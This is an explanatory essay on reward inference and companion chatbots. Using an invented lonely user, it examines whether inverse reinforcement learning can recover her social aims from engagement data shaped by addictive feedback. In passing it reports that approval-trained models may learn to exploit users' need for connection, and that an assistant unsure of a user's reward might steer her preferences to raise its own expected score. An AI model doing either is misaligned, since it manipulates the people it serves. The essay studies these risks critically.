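# Can reward inference recover what a lonely person wants from behaviour shaped by addictive feedback?

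## Inferring what a lonely person wants from what they do

Reward inference estimates a person's aims from a record of their behaviour. It produces a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much the person values it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on recovering the objective behind optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell brought it into artificial intelligence in 2000 with inverse reinforcement learning, which is still the main form of reward inference. This method reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

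Companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations and often act as a friend or partner, are a difficult case for reward inference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Companion chatbot companies hold detailed records of engagement, including session length, messages sent and return visits. If a company has tuned its service to raise these figures, it is unclear how much we can learn from them about what a lonely user wants for their social life.

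### Ruth's evenings

Ruth, an invented example, lives alone in a city she moved to two years ago. She has a free hour at nine each evening, when she either opens a companion chatbot or contacts her friend Ana. Over 100 evenings she opens the chatbot 88 times.

To infer Ruth's aims, an analyst first describes her evenings as a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. A state includes everything relevant to her choice, such as how low she feels, whether Ana answered her last message and what the chatbot wrote yesterday. The actions are her two options. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and her action. For example, calling Ana tonight makes it more likely that Ana calls back on Thursday. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each state, and a policy describes what Ruth does in each state.

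Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term "planner" for what connects a person's values with her behaviour. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes everything about how the person decides, including short-sightedness and bias. They write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy. The analyst sees only π, so he has to assume something about how Ruth decides before he can use the record of her evenings to infer what she values.

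### The naive calculation

The usual assumption is noisy rationality: people choose better options more often, and their errors are random. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the general rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)). Here Q\* is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after, and β sets how sharply the person favours the better option. If each evening stands on its own and β equals 1, the rule shrinks to

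P(a) ∝ exp(R(a)).

With two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives the difference in reward directly:

R(chatbot) − R(friend) = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.

The inferred reward for Ruth is therefore 2 units higher for an evening with the chatbot than for an evening with Ana. The units have no meaning outside the rule, where a gap of 2 means that a noisily rational person picks the better option about seven times as often as the other. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the predicted choices, and if β were 0.5, the same record would yield a gap of 4.

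More data would make the estimate more precise but would do little to resolve the main difficulty, which is the assumption used to infer a value from a frequency. A hundred evenings put the estimate between about 1.4 and 2.6 with 95% confidence, and ten thousand evenings at the same rate would narrow that range to between 1.93 and 2.05.

Treating each evening separately leaves out the benefits of calling Ana that come over months, but including them makes the conclusion harsher. Under the full rule, which uses Q\*, we assume Ruth has already counted the friendship she might build, so 88 evenings with the chatbot would mean that she weighed that friendship and still preferred the chatbot.

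Researchers have respectable reasons for using the rule anyway. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says it has been used to explain how people bet and which parts of an advert they look at. The rule also follows from a model of a person who starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which action is best. But the paper also says that the rule handles irrelevant alternatives badly, a problem it associates with Debreu (1960). If Ruth installed a second chatbot identical to the first, the rule would predict that the share of evenings she spends with Ana would fall from 12% to about 6%, though nothing about Ana had changed.

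Economists derived the same formula differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and explain that economists treat the person as choosing optimally while the observer sees only part of the situation. Ruth's 12 evenings with Ana would then be optimal choices made for reasons the observer can't see, such as Ana's birthday or a chatbot outage. An engineer may read the same evenings as random error. Neither reading allows for the possibility that matters for Ruth, which is that the other 88 evenings were the mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if noisy rationality cannot explain someone's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from the behaviour alone.

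### Why choices came to stand for preferences

The calculation assumes that what people choose shows what they prefer, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Researchers in both fields had practical reasons to rely on it.

Economists wanted to predict the effects of policies that nobody had tried, and to judge whether people would be better off under them. A summary of past behaviour cannot do that when the past contains too little variation. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated other rates. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most citizens better off, increase total tax revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions.

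Engineers could not write down the reward function for tasks that people can demonstrate, such as scrambling an egg well. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Inferring what drivers want from the routes they choose is fairly safe, because the terrain does not change to exploit their bad habits.

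Online services adopted the assumption along with the methods. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that the assumption fails for these services even if the company only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

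Their model shows when engagement measures benefit. It splits the user into a reflective part and an impulsive part, and content arrives one item at a time. After each item, the reflective part wants to continue with probability q. If it alone decides, the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) items, which is 5 items when q is 0.8 and 10 when q is 0.9. A longer session then means a happier user, provided the content is better than whatever else the user could be doing. But suppose each item also triggers the impulsive part with probability p, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Sessions grow longer when either q or p rises, so a log of session lengths does not separate the two, even though a rise in p means more time spent after the user has stopped getting anything out of it.

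### Where addictive feedback enters

Ruth's chatbot, unlike a bowl of chips, changes in response to her. The company trains or tunes the service to raise a score, called the platform reward. Suppose this score is the number of evenings on which users return. The company tries variations in tone, memory and timing, and keeps the ones after which more users come back. Ruth also learns that the chatbot answers warmly within a second, whereas Ana may not reply until morning. By nine o'clock, Ruth is reaching for the phone before she has thought about it. The record the analyst receives results from both processes.

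No one at the company needs to have intended this. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train AI models to win people's approval in brief, isolated conversations and then deploy them for sustained use, so a model may learn to exploit people's susceptibility to social connection because that earns approval.

Suppose that Ruth divided her evenings equally between Ana and the chatbot in her first month, and that the chatbot's share reached 88% only in the sixth. By the naive method, she was indifferent in the first month, and the chatbot was worth 2 units more to her than Ana in the sixth. She may have discovered that the chatbot does her good. Or the company may have found addictive feedback, meaning responses that raise the urge to use a service without a matching rise in benefit to the user. Such an urge is called craving, a pull to continue or return that does not depend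 on how much the user benefits. If craving adds to the log-odds of opening the chatbot, then a benefit gap of 2 with no craving produces 88%, and so does a craving of 3 in someone who benefits 1 unit more from Ana than from the chatbot.

Surveys of real users show the same ambiguity. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, a platform of chatbots with invented personas. People who had used it for longer also used it more intensively. The researchers say this is consistent with a cycle in which use leads to more use, but it is equally consistent with people who like the service staying and the rest leaving.

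### Wanting and liking

The best evidence that people can be drawn to something out of proportion to what it gives them comes from research on drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory they proposed in 1993, which separates "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward and its cues, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They hold that dopamine drives "wanting" but not liking. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never pursued food, but still showed normal facial signs of pleasure when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without making them like it more.

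On this theory, addiction develops when repeated drug use makes the wanting system hyperreactive in vulnerable people. The change can last for years, and cues such as a place or a vivid memory trigger the heightened wanting. Liking for the drug doesn't have to decline. In one ten-year study, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

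In one experiment in the review, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and insisted that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. An analyst who applied the rule P(a) ∝ exp(R(a)) to those presses would infer that the users valued the low dose, contrary to what the users said.

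How far this applies to Ruth is uncertain. Robinson and Berridge built the theory for drugs, and say they extended it to gambling, binge eating and similar behaviours only after brain-imaging evidence accumulated over the past decade. They report that uncertainty strengthens a cue's pull, since rats are more attracted to a cue that precedes food half the time than to one that always does. An app with unpredictable rewards might have a similar effect, but the review does not discuss companion chatbots.

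Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in conversations with AI. For four weeks, participants talked every weekday to versions of one language model that the researchers had made warmer or colder. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The sadness people felt when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions. The researchers acknowledge that novelty also fades while attachment deepens in a good friendship, but participants' sense that the AI understood them fell over the same period. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and sadness at a loss is at best a rough sign of craving.

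Rival accounts of addiction would lead an analyst to different planners. If people mainly take drugs to escape distress, as Koob and colleagues have long argued, then the drug brings real relief, and by analogy Ruth's chatbot may be worth a good deal to her on a bad evening. If she opens it out of habit, the hour itself triggers the action, without her weighing what it is worth. Some theorists regard drug use in addiction as a choice like any other, in which case an analyst could still rely on revealed preference. Robinson and Berridge answer that sensitised wanting distorts the mechanisms of choice, so a person can resist many times, respond to incentives and still give in.

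"Wanting" in this sense is also narrower than the everyday word. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* contrasts it with cognitive wanting, which aims at a goal and draws on memories and expectations of what an action will bring. The two usually occur together, but Ruth can cognitively want to see more of Ana while a notification triggers "wanting" in the narrower sense.

### What loneliness is and how researchers measure it

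The World Health Organization (WHO) describes loneliness as the painful feeling that arises from a gap between desired and actual social connections, and estimates that it affects 1 in 6 people worldwide (*Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death*, 2025). WHO distinguishes it from social isolation, the objective lack of sufficient connections. A person can be lonely despite having many acquaintances, or isolated without being lonely.

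Psychologists define loneliness slightly differently: the two widely cited definitions in *The Psychological Structure of Loneliness* concern relationships as the person perceives them. The gap between the connection Ruth wants and the connection she perceives can close in several ways. She may see more of Ana, come to want less from other people, or begin to count the chatbot as company. In the last case, the gap narrows even though no new person has entered her life.

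The standard measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, first released in 1978. According to *An exploratory psychometric network analysis of loneliness scales*, the current version has 20 items, such as how often the respondent feels that they lack companionship. Respondents answer each item from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"). Nine items describe the absence of loneliness, so researchers reverse those scores before adding up the total, which ranges from 20 to 80. The items agree well with one another, with a reliability coefficient of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Large surveys often use only three items, and *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults* cites a correlation of 0.82 between the short form and the full one.

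Such figures show that the scale measures something consistently. But if Ruth's score fell from 52 to 44 over six months, an analyst could not tell from the total whether she had gained a friend, lowered her hopes or started to think of the chatbot as a companion.

### Three candidates for what Ruth wants

A social wellbeing objective is what a person wants for their social life, and it can be defined by at least three standards. The first is lasting connection, which is whether Ruth will have people a year from now whom she can call and who call her. The second is felt experience, which is how her evenings and the hours around them feel, including how lonely she is. The third is considered preference, which is what she would choose on informed reflection, when she isn't tempted.

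The same evening can rank differently depending on the standard. A stilted phone call with Ana may leave Ruth feeling worse that night but keep the friendship going. An hour with the chatbot may be the most pleasant of her day but bring no lasting benefit. Even when Ruth knows all this, her considered preference might still be for an undemanding hour with the chatbot after work.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective part's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. That choice is reasonable, but no amount of usage data could establish that it is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, which are claims about what counts as a person's mistake or real aim that observation cannot establish.

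We could ask Ruth what she wants instead of inferring it, but people's answers can vary with the question. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to pick their main reason for using chatbots from a list, 11.8% chose companionship. When the same people wrote about their chatbot in their own words, 51% described it as a friend, companion, romantic partner or something similar.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can infer Ruth's objective from 88 evenings, whichever standard they use. Armstrong and Mindermann maintain that behaviour alone cannot reveal it, because any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Others expect a correct model of the user, including her craving, to make recovery possible. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives them some support, since it found that getting just the type of a person's bias right led to much better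 inference than assuming noisy rationality. A more practical group would add other evidence, such as surveys and experiments, to the behavioural record to work out which part of the 2 units is benefit. The most radical position is that there is no fixed objective to recover, because six months with the chatbot may have changed what Ruth wants as well as what she does.

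## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal the objective

### What stays ambiguous when the user is rational

Suppose Ruth is noisily rational, meaning she has no craving and her errors are random. The analyst can study unlimited evenings. He knows the transition rule and her discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each evening she waits for it. He still can't determine her reward function.

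Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the proof. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace Ruth's reward function R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the state on the next evening. Ruth now receives a bonus for the state she is in and pays back, on average, the discounted bonus of the state she moves to. Over a run of evenings each payment cancels the bonus that follows it. All that remains is Φ(s) for tonight's state, which is the same whichever option she picks. A noisily rational person responds only to differences between her options, so Ruth behaves under R′ exactly as she did under R.

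Researchers call Φ a potential. Kang credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that two reward functions that produce the same noisily rational behaviour differ essentially only by a potential. Ruth's behaviour therefore determines her reward only up to a potential that depends on the state.

Rewards that differ only by a potential can represent quite different wants. In an invented example, Ruth's friendship with Ana is either warm or lapsed, and γ is 0.9. Contacting Ana keeps a warm friendship warm, while an evening with the chatbot gives it a one-in-five chance of lapsing. Suppose Ruth cares only about how the evening goes, and an evening is worth 2 units with the chatbot and 0 with Ana. Now add a potential of 10 for a warm friendship and 0 for a lapsed one. While the friendship is warm, tonight's reward becomes 0 + 10 − 9 = 1 for contacting Ana and 2 + 10 − 7.2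 = 4.8 for the chatbot.

| While the friendship is warm | Ruth cares only about the evening | Ruth also values the friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Reward tonight from contacting Ana | 0 | 1 |
| Reward tonight from the chatbot | 2 | 4.8 |
| Expected future loss from choosing the chatbot | 0 | 1.8 |
| Overall advantage of the chatbot | 2 | 2 |
| Share of evenings with the chatbot | 88% | 88% |

The Ruth who values the friendship finds calls much more of an effort than chatting, but makes some anyway because she doesn't want to lose Ana. The Ruth who cares only about the evening doesn't have that reason to call, yet their records are identical. So even with a perfect model of a rational user, we can't tell from her behaviour how much she wants a pleasant evening and how much she wants lasting connection.

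The two Ruths would behave differently if Ana turned out to be a friend who never drifts away. The Ruth who cares only about the evening would still open the chatbot on 88% of evenings, while the Ruth who had been calling to protect the friendship could stop worrying about it and would open the chatbot on 98%.

This suggests that watching the same person under different conditions could help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that the ambiguity disappears if the analyst can observe optimal behaviour across environments that cover all possible transition rules. Nobody can observe Ruth under every way her friends might respond to neglect, but a few well-chosen changes to her conditions would at least narrow down what she might want.

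Economists usually take a shortcut and assume a value for the reward of one action in every state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, and the model took its cost as given. Kang proves that this assumption is enough to recover the remaining rewards, and describes it as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. But in Ruth's case, an analyst who sets the value of contacting Ana to zero in every state will conclude that Ruth cares only about the evening, even if she treasures the friendship.

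Machine-learning researchers have instead tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. According to Kang, this removes the ambiguity only when the reward depends on the state alone, transitions involve no chance, the states connect in the right way and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Ruth's evenings fail the second condition, because Ana sometimes answers and sometimes doesn't.

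### When the analyst does not know how the person decides

The discussion so far has assumed that the analyst has the right planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the ambiguity that remains under each of the field's most common behavioural models, and how far real behaviour may depart from a model before the inference goes wrong. But the paper concedes that it is practically impossible to capture the true relationship between human preferences and behaviour fully in a simple model. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an analyst can infer without assuming a model.

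They are generous to him in other respects. He knows the environment and he knows what Ruth would do in every state, so he can already predict her perfectly and another thousand evenings would teach him nothing. (Their formal setting has no randomness in the policy, but it covers Ruth if the state includes whatever tips each evening one way or the other.)

Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They rightly call the proof trivial. We can choose any reward function, such as one on which Ruth values only silence, and pair it with a planner that returns her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. This pair predicts all 88 evenings with the chatbot and all 12 with Ana.

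One can put the same point in terms of probability. To compare two candidate reward functions, the analyst needs the probability of Ruth's policy under each:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. Without P(p), a prior view of which ways of deciding are likely, the left-hand side has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

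The argument here uses a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. If an assistant arranges Ruth's evenings without knowing her reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. This worst-case result means the analyst can't rule out a disaster, but it gives no reason to think that one is likely.

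In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer wrote that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the result about regret, and that extending it to human preferences can't have taken much work. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the one about simplicity.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often face the same difficulty and still draw conclusions. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and a sensible person picks a simple one. The planner that ignores its input seems contrived, so perhaps Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations, would rule it out.

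Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. They construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy but that no one would accept as an account of a person. For Ruth, the pairs would be as follows.

- **No desires.** Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner returns her actual policy regardless. She opens the chatbot or contacts Ana by rote.
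- **Desire for whatever she does.** Her reward is 1 for the action she in fact takes in each state and 0 for the other, and she greedily picks the larger immediate reward.
- **Aversion to whatever she does.** Her reward is −1 for the action she in fact takes and 0 for the other, and she always picks the smaller.

It takes a couple of lines of algebra to prove that all three reproduce the policy.

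The three pairs above are also very simple. A program that produces any planner-reward pair that fits Ruth's behaviour, including the true pair, needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce her policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three pairs. These pairs are therefore close to the minimum complexity, and an analyst who searches for the simplest fitting pair has no reason to reject them.

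Armstrong and Mindermann's proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the few operations the proof uses are all short to write. This condition is needed because a program's length depends on the language, and one could design a perverse language in which the true account of Ruth is the single character "0". The requirement is mild for ordinary languages, though Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining "reasonable" in general is a long-standing open problem.

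Under the same condition they prove a more worrying result, that a person who competently pursues what she values and one who competently pursues the opposite of what she values are about equally simple and behave identically. For any planner p, its negative, −p, is the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. If p and R together give Ruth's policy, then so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. Writing down the minus signs takes almost no code, so the second description is barely more complex than the first.

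Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair in which the person has no desires still counts as simple if long running times are also penalised, and that the other two do as well under an extra technical assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar complexity would exclude all three pairs, but other artificial pairs that spread the complexity more evenly would replace them.

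Only the last step of the argument is unproven. They conjecture that the true account of a person, or at least one that people would find reasonable, is much more complex than the simplest pairs. If so, Occam's razor would actively favour the absurd accounts.

They give several reasons for this. A reasonable account has to state how large each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also involves judgements that people disagree about. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked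 for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

These arguments make it plausible that the true account of Ruth is complicated, but her behaviour is complicated too. They don't show that the true account is more complicated than the shortest program that generates her behaviour. That program might work by representing what she wants and how she decides. If so, the pair with no desires would contain the true account and be slightly longer. Few physicists worry about the same complaint in their own field, where "the laws of nature are that everything happens as it does" is a short recipe once somebody has supplied the complete history of the universe.

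The comparison with physics is limited because a physicist mostly wants to predict, and an analyst who has Ruth's policy can already predict her behaviour. The analyst wants to separate her aim from her way of pursuing it, and two programs that separate them differently can predict equally well.

It is also unclear how close "close to the minimum" is. Under the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, so a gap of ten bits would favour the shorter of two explanations by about 1,000 to 1. The reviewer who called the simplicity result novel also objected that if the constants in the proofs were large, the absurd pairs would merely be among an enormous number of fairly simple ones. The same reviewer found the assumption about complexity under-supported, but was persuaded by the reply and raised the paper's score.

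These objections are weakest against the negated pair. Even if the simplest program does represent what Ruth wants, somebody still has to decide whether the numbers in it are benefits or costs. Code that minimises a cost is no longer than code that maximises a benefit, so there is no reason to expect the program with the right sign to be shorter.

### Ruth with the signs reversed

The naive calculation put the chatbot 2 units ahead of Ana. If we reverse the signs of both the rewards and the exponent in the choice rule, Ana is worth 2 units more to Ruth than the chatbot, but Ruth chooses with probability proportional to exp(−R(a)), so she picks the worse option more often. The predicted share of evenings with the chatbot is still 88%.

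An assistant trying to help Ruth would do opposite things in the two cases. If the chatbot is worth more to her, the assistant might put it on her home screen and answer Ana's messages for her. If Ana is worth more to her, the assistant might hide the app at nine and dial Ana's number.

The reversed reading is ridiculous as an account of Ruth's whole life. It would mean that she cooks carefully because she wants to burn dinner and catches her train because she wants to miss it. The analyst is right to reject it, but he does so because he believes that people mostly pursue what is good for them, and that belief did not come from the record.

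Addictive feedback makes the belief that Ruth acts in her own interests least reliable at nine o'clock, the hour in question. She could be sensible about dinner and trains and still act against her interests then, because a company has spent six months selecting whatever brings her back. A planner that pursues her interests all day except for one hour, when it works against them, takes longer to describe than one that pursues them throughout, so a preference for simplicity counts somewhat against it. But addictive feedback is a known process that could produce such a planner.

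In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar case, in which advertising systems manipulate people into buying a product and then infer that people must really like it. To model this, they add a switch to every state. In Ruth's case, she decides as she would have without the tuned chatbot when the switch is off, and does what the service has steered her towards when it is on.

Suppose the analyst has both records, with the chatbot's share at 50% before the tuning and 88% after it. The comparison does eliminate one explanation, that Ruth is rational in both conditions and wants the same thing in both, since she would then have behaved the same way. Three explanations remain:

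- She is rational throughout, and the chatbot really is what she wants once it has been tuned.
- The service has taken over her choices, but happens to have steered her to exactly what she wants.
- The service has taken over her choices and steered her away from what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's reward function as putting them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function badly. This describes what people fear about Ruth's chatbot, but an analyst can't apply the definition without already knowing her reward function.

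They add a concern about systems that try to serve people while uncertain what those people want. Such a system might be nearly sure that Ruth wants friends, but give a small probability to her wanting something very easy to supply in bulk, such as long chats. If it can steer her into wanting long chats without much loss of friendship, its expected score may go up. So a system might override her even though it is only trying to maximise its estimate of her reward.

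### Identical sessions, different benefits

Planners that ignore their input and people who pursue the opposite of what they want are extreme cases. A more realistic model of Ruth might leave less doubt about what she wants, and the model of Kleinberg and colleagues is a fair test of whether it does. As before, q is the chance that the reflective part wants another item, and p is the chance that the impulsive part keeps the user going regardless.

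The model needs two more quantities to relate behaviour to benefit. The first is v, the average value of each item to the reflective part while it is still interested. The second is W, the value of what the user could have done instead with the time each item takes. With a chatbot, each reply can be treated as an item.

A session then has two stretches. In the first, the user is still getting something out of it, and gains v − W per item for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that she has had enough, but stays for as long as the impulsive part keeps responding, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these brings her nothing and costs her W. Her average session length, E[T], and her average net utility, E[S], are therefore

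E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second quantity would be negative, the reflective part sees this coming and she doesn't visit at all.

The following numbers are invented and do not come from the paper. Let v be 6 and W be 1, and consider two versions of Ruth.

| | q | p | Replies she wants | Replies after she has had enough | Average session | Net utility |
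|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants a long talk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 49 |
| Ruth wants a short talk | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1 |

If Ruth wants a long talk, she gets one and stays for about one reply too many. If she wants a short talk, she is finished after two replies on average but stays for nine more. The company sees an average of 11 replies in both cases, but Ruth benefits 49 times as much in one case as in the other.

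It would be natural to look beyond the average, since a person who can't tear herself away might have a different spread of session lengths from a person who is enjoying herself. In this model she doesn't. The length of a session is the sum of two independent waiting times, less one item that they share. One is the wait until the reflective part has had enough, which depends only on q. The other is the wait until the impulsive part lets go, which depends on p in exactly the same way. A sum is the same in either order, so exchanging q and p changes nothing. The probability that a session lasts t items is

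P(T = t) = (1 − q)(1 − p)(qᵗ − pᵗ)/(q − p),

and swapping the two letters leaves it as it was. For both versions of Ruth, 5% of sessions last one reply, 7% last two, and so on for every length. A million logged sessions would produce the same histogram.

Even an analyst who knew which probability was which could not infer v from session length, because v does not appear in the formula for it. If the Ruth who wants a long talk got 2 units from each reply instead of 6, her net utility would fall from 49 to 9, but her sessions would be just as long.

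The ambiguity gets worse when the company tunes the service. Suppose that at first nothing about the chatbot triggers the impulsive part of the Ruth who wants a short talk, so p is 0. She stays for 2 replies on average, and her net utility is 10. The company tries changes that raise p and keeps those that lengthen sessions. Her sessions grow from 2 replies to 12, while her net utility falls from 10 to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with zero net utility. If p rises any further, she suddenly quits. Until then, the company's charts look the same as they would if it had been making the conversations better.

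Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, however, that maximising session length gives users close to the greatest possible benefit when no content has a high p and all of it is about equally valuable. To learn whether a service meets these conditions, they look at evidence other than session lengths, such as surveys and how many people choose to come back.

The perfect match between the two histograms depends on the basic model's assumption that the reflective part is equally likely to lose interest after every item. The paper also works out a version in which interest fades steadily and the user is ready to leave after a fixed number of items. Every session would then be that fixed number plus a random tail, and an analyst who knew this could estimate p from the tail. He still wouldn't know the net utility, because quickly fading interest in valuable content and slowly fading interest in poorer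 content can lead to the same fixed number.

The model is also simpler than Ruth's situation in ways that probably make the analyst's task look easier than it is. In the model, content does not adapt to the user, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what she has written. The model also omits how past use can change what a person gets from future use, which Kleinberg and colleagues note is part of formal models of addiction.

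### How people read each other's aims

People are very good at interpreting behaviour, which would be strange if behaviour were so uninformative. Ana could probably guess what Ruth wants from an evening with better than chance accuracy. People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day and often agree about them.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer this objection by arguing that the theorem applies to people too, so people must be relying on normative assumptions, such as beliefs about what people are likely to want. Because most people share these assumptions, they hardly notice using them, and their conclusions seem to come straight from the behaviour.

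A poker hand in another of their appendices illustrates this. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat with only one holding, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have the winning cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win so that he feels flattered, and have concluded from his confident manner that he will. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but either would make her call.

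If we knew how Alice reached her decision, we could tell whether she was after the money, because she estimated her chances from the cards, or after Bob, because she watched his face. But behaviour alone doesn't give the analyst this information, and he would still have to know which of her mental processes represent the cards and which represent Bob. With a real Alice, people would watch what she does on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because the observers already make many normative assumptions.

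Their answer explains why people agree with each other, but it doesn't show that they are right, since people can share a mistaken assumption. Still, the everyday success of such guesses is some evidence that the assumptions are good in familiar settings, where friends and relatives have corrected people all their lives. A companion chatbot is not yet a familiar setting. Ana may see Ruth's evenings on the app as a bad habit, while a colleague who also uses it sees a harmless comfort, though neither is mistaken about what Ruth did.

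Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planner and reward will allow an analyst to infer the rest from enough data. One candidate assumption is that Ruth's plans at breakfast are a better guide to what she wants than what she does at nine. Most people would probably accept this, and it would make a record of broken plans evidence of craving. But someone who thinks Ruth makes the plans to please her mother and then spends her evenings doing what she enjoys would draw the opposite conclusion from the same record.

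## The case that a correct model of the user makes recovery possible

Supporters of this position can accept everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved. The theorem shows that an analyst who assumes nothing about how Ruth decides cannot recover what she wants, but psychologists have described in detail how people give in to temptation, misjudge risks and abandon plans. An analyst can build these weaknesses into the planner and estimate their strength together with the reward function. On this view, the naive calculation went wrong because it used the wrong planner, and a better planner would fix it.

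### Building the weakness into the planner

The idea goes back to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats every departure from optimal choice as random error might predict this person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they value.

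The weakness they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply at first and more gently as the delay grows. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. In an invented example, k is 1 and each step is a day. An hour with the chatbot gives Ruth 4 units of reward at once, and a call to Ana gives her 7 units the next day, when she feels less alone.

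| | Chatbot | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ruth the evening before | 4/2 = 2 | 7/3 ≈ 2.3 |
| Value to Ruth at nine o'clock | 4 | 7/2 = 3.5 |

One evening, Ruth plans to call Ana the next day. At nine o'clock the next day, she opens the chatbot instead. Someone who discounted future rewards by the same fraction for each day of delay would never switch like this, because waiting would shrink the value of the call and the chatbot in the same proportion.

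The analyst also needs to know whether Ruth expects the switch. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, who expect to stick to their plans, from sophisticated ones, who predict their own lapses. In their example, simulated people look for lunch on a small grid. Alice is naive. She sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up there instead. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

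Alice's route was poor whatever she wanted, since another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If her choices aren't just very noisy, the best explanation is that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to walk past them. The analyst infers her weakness and her preference together, by considering many possible people with different tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and using Bayes' rule to work out which of them probably took that route.

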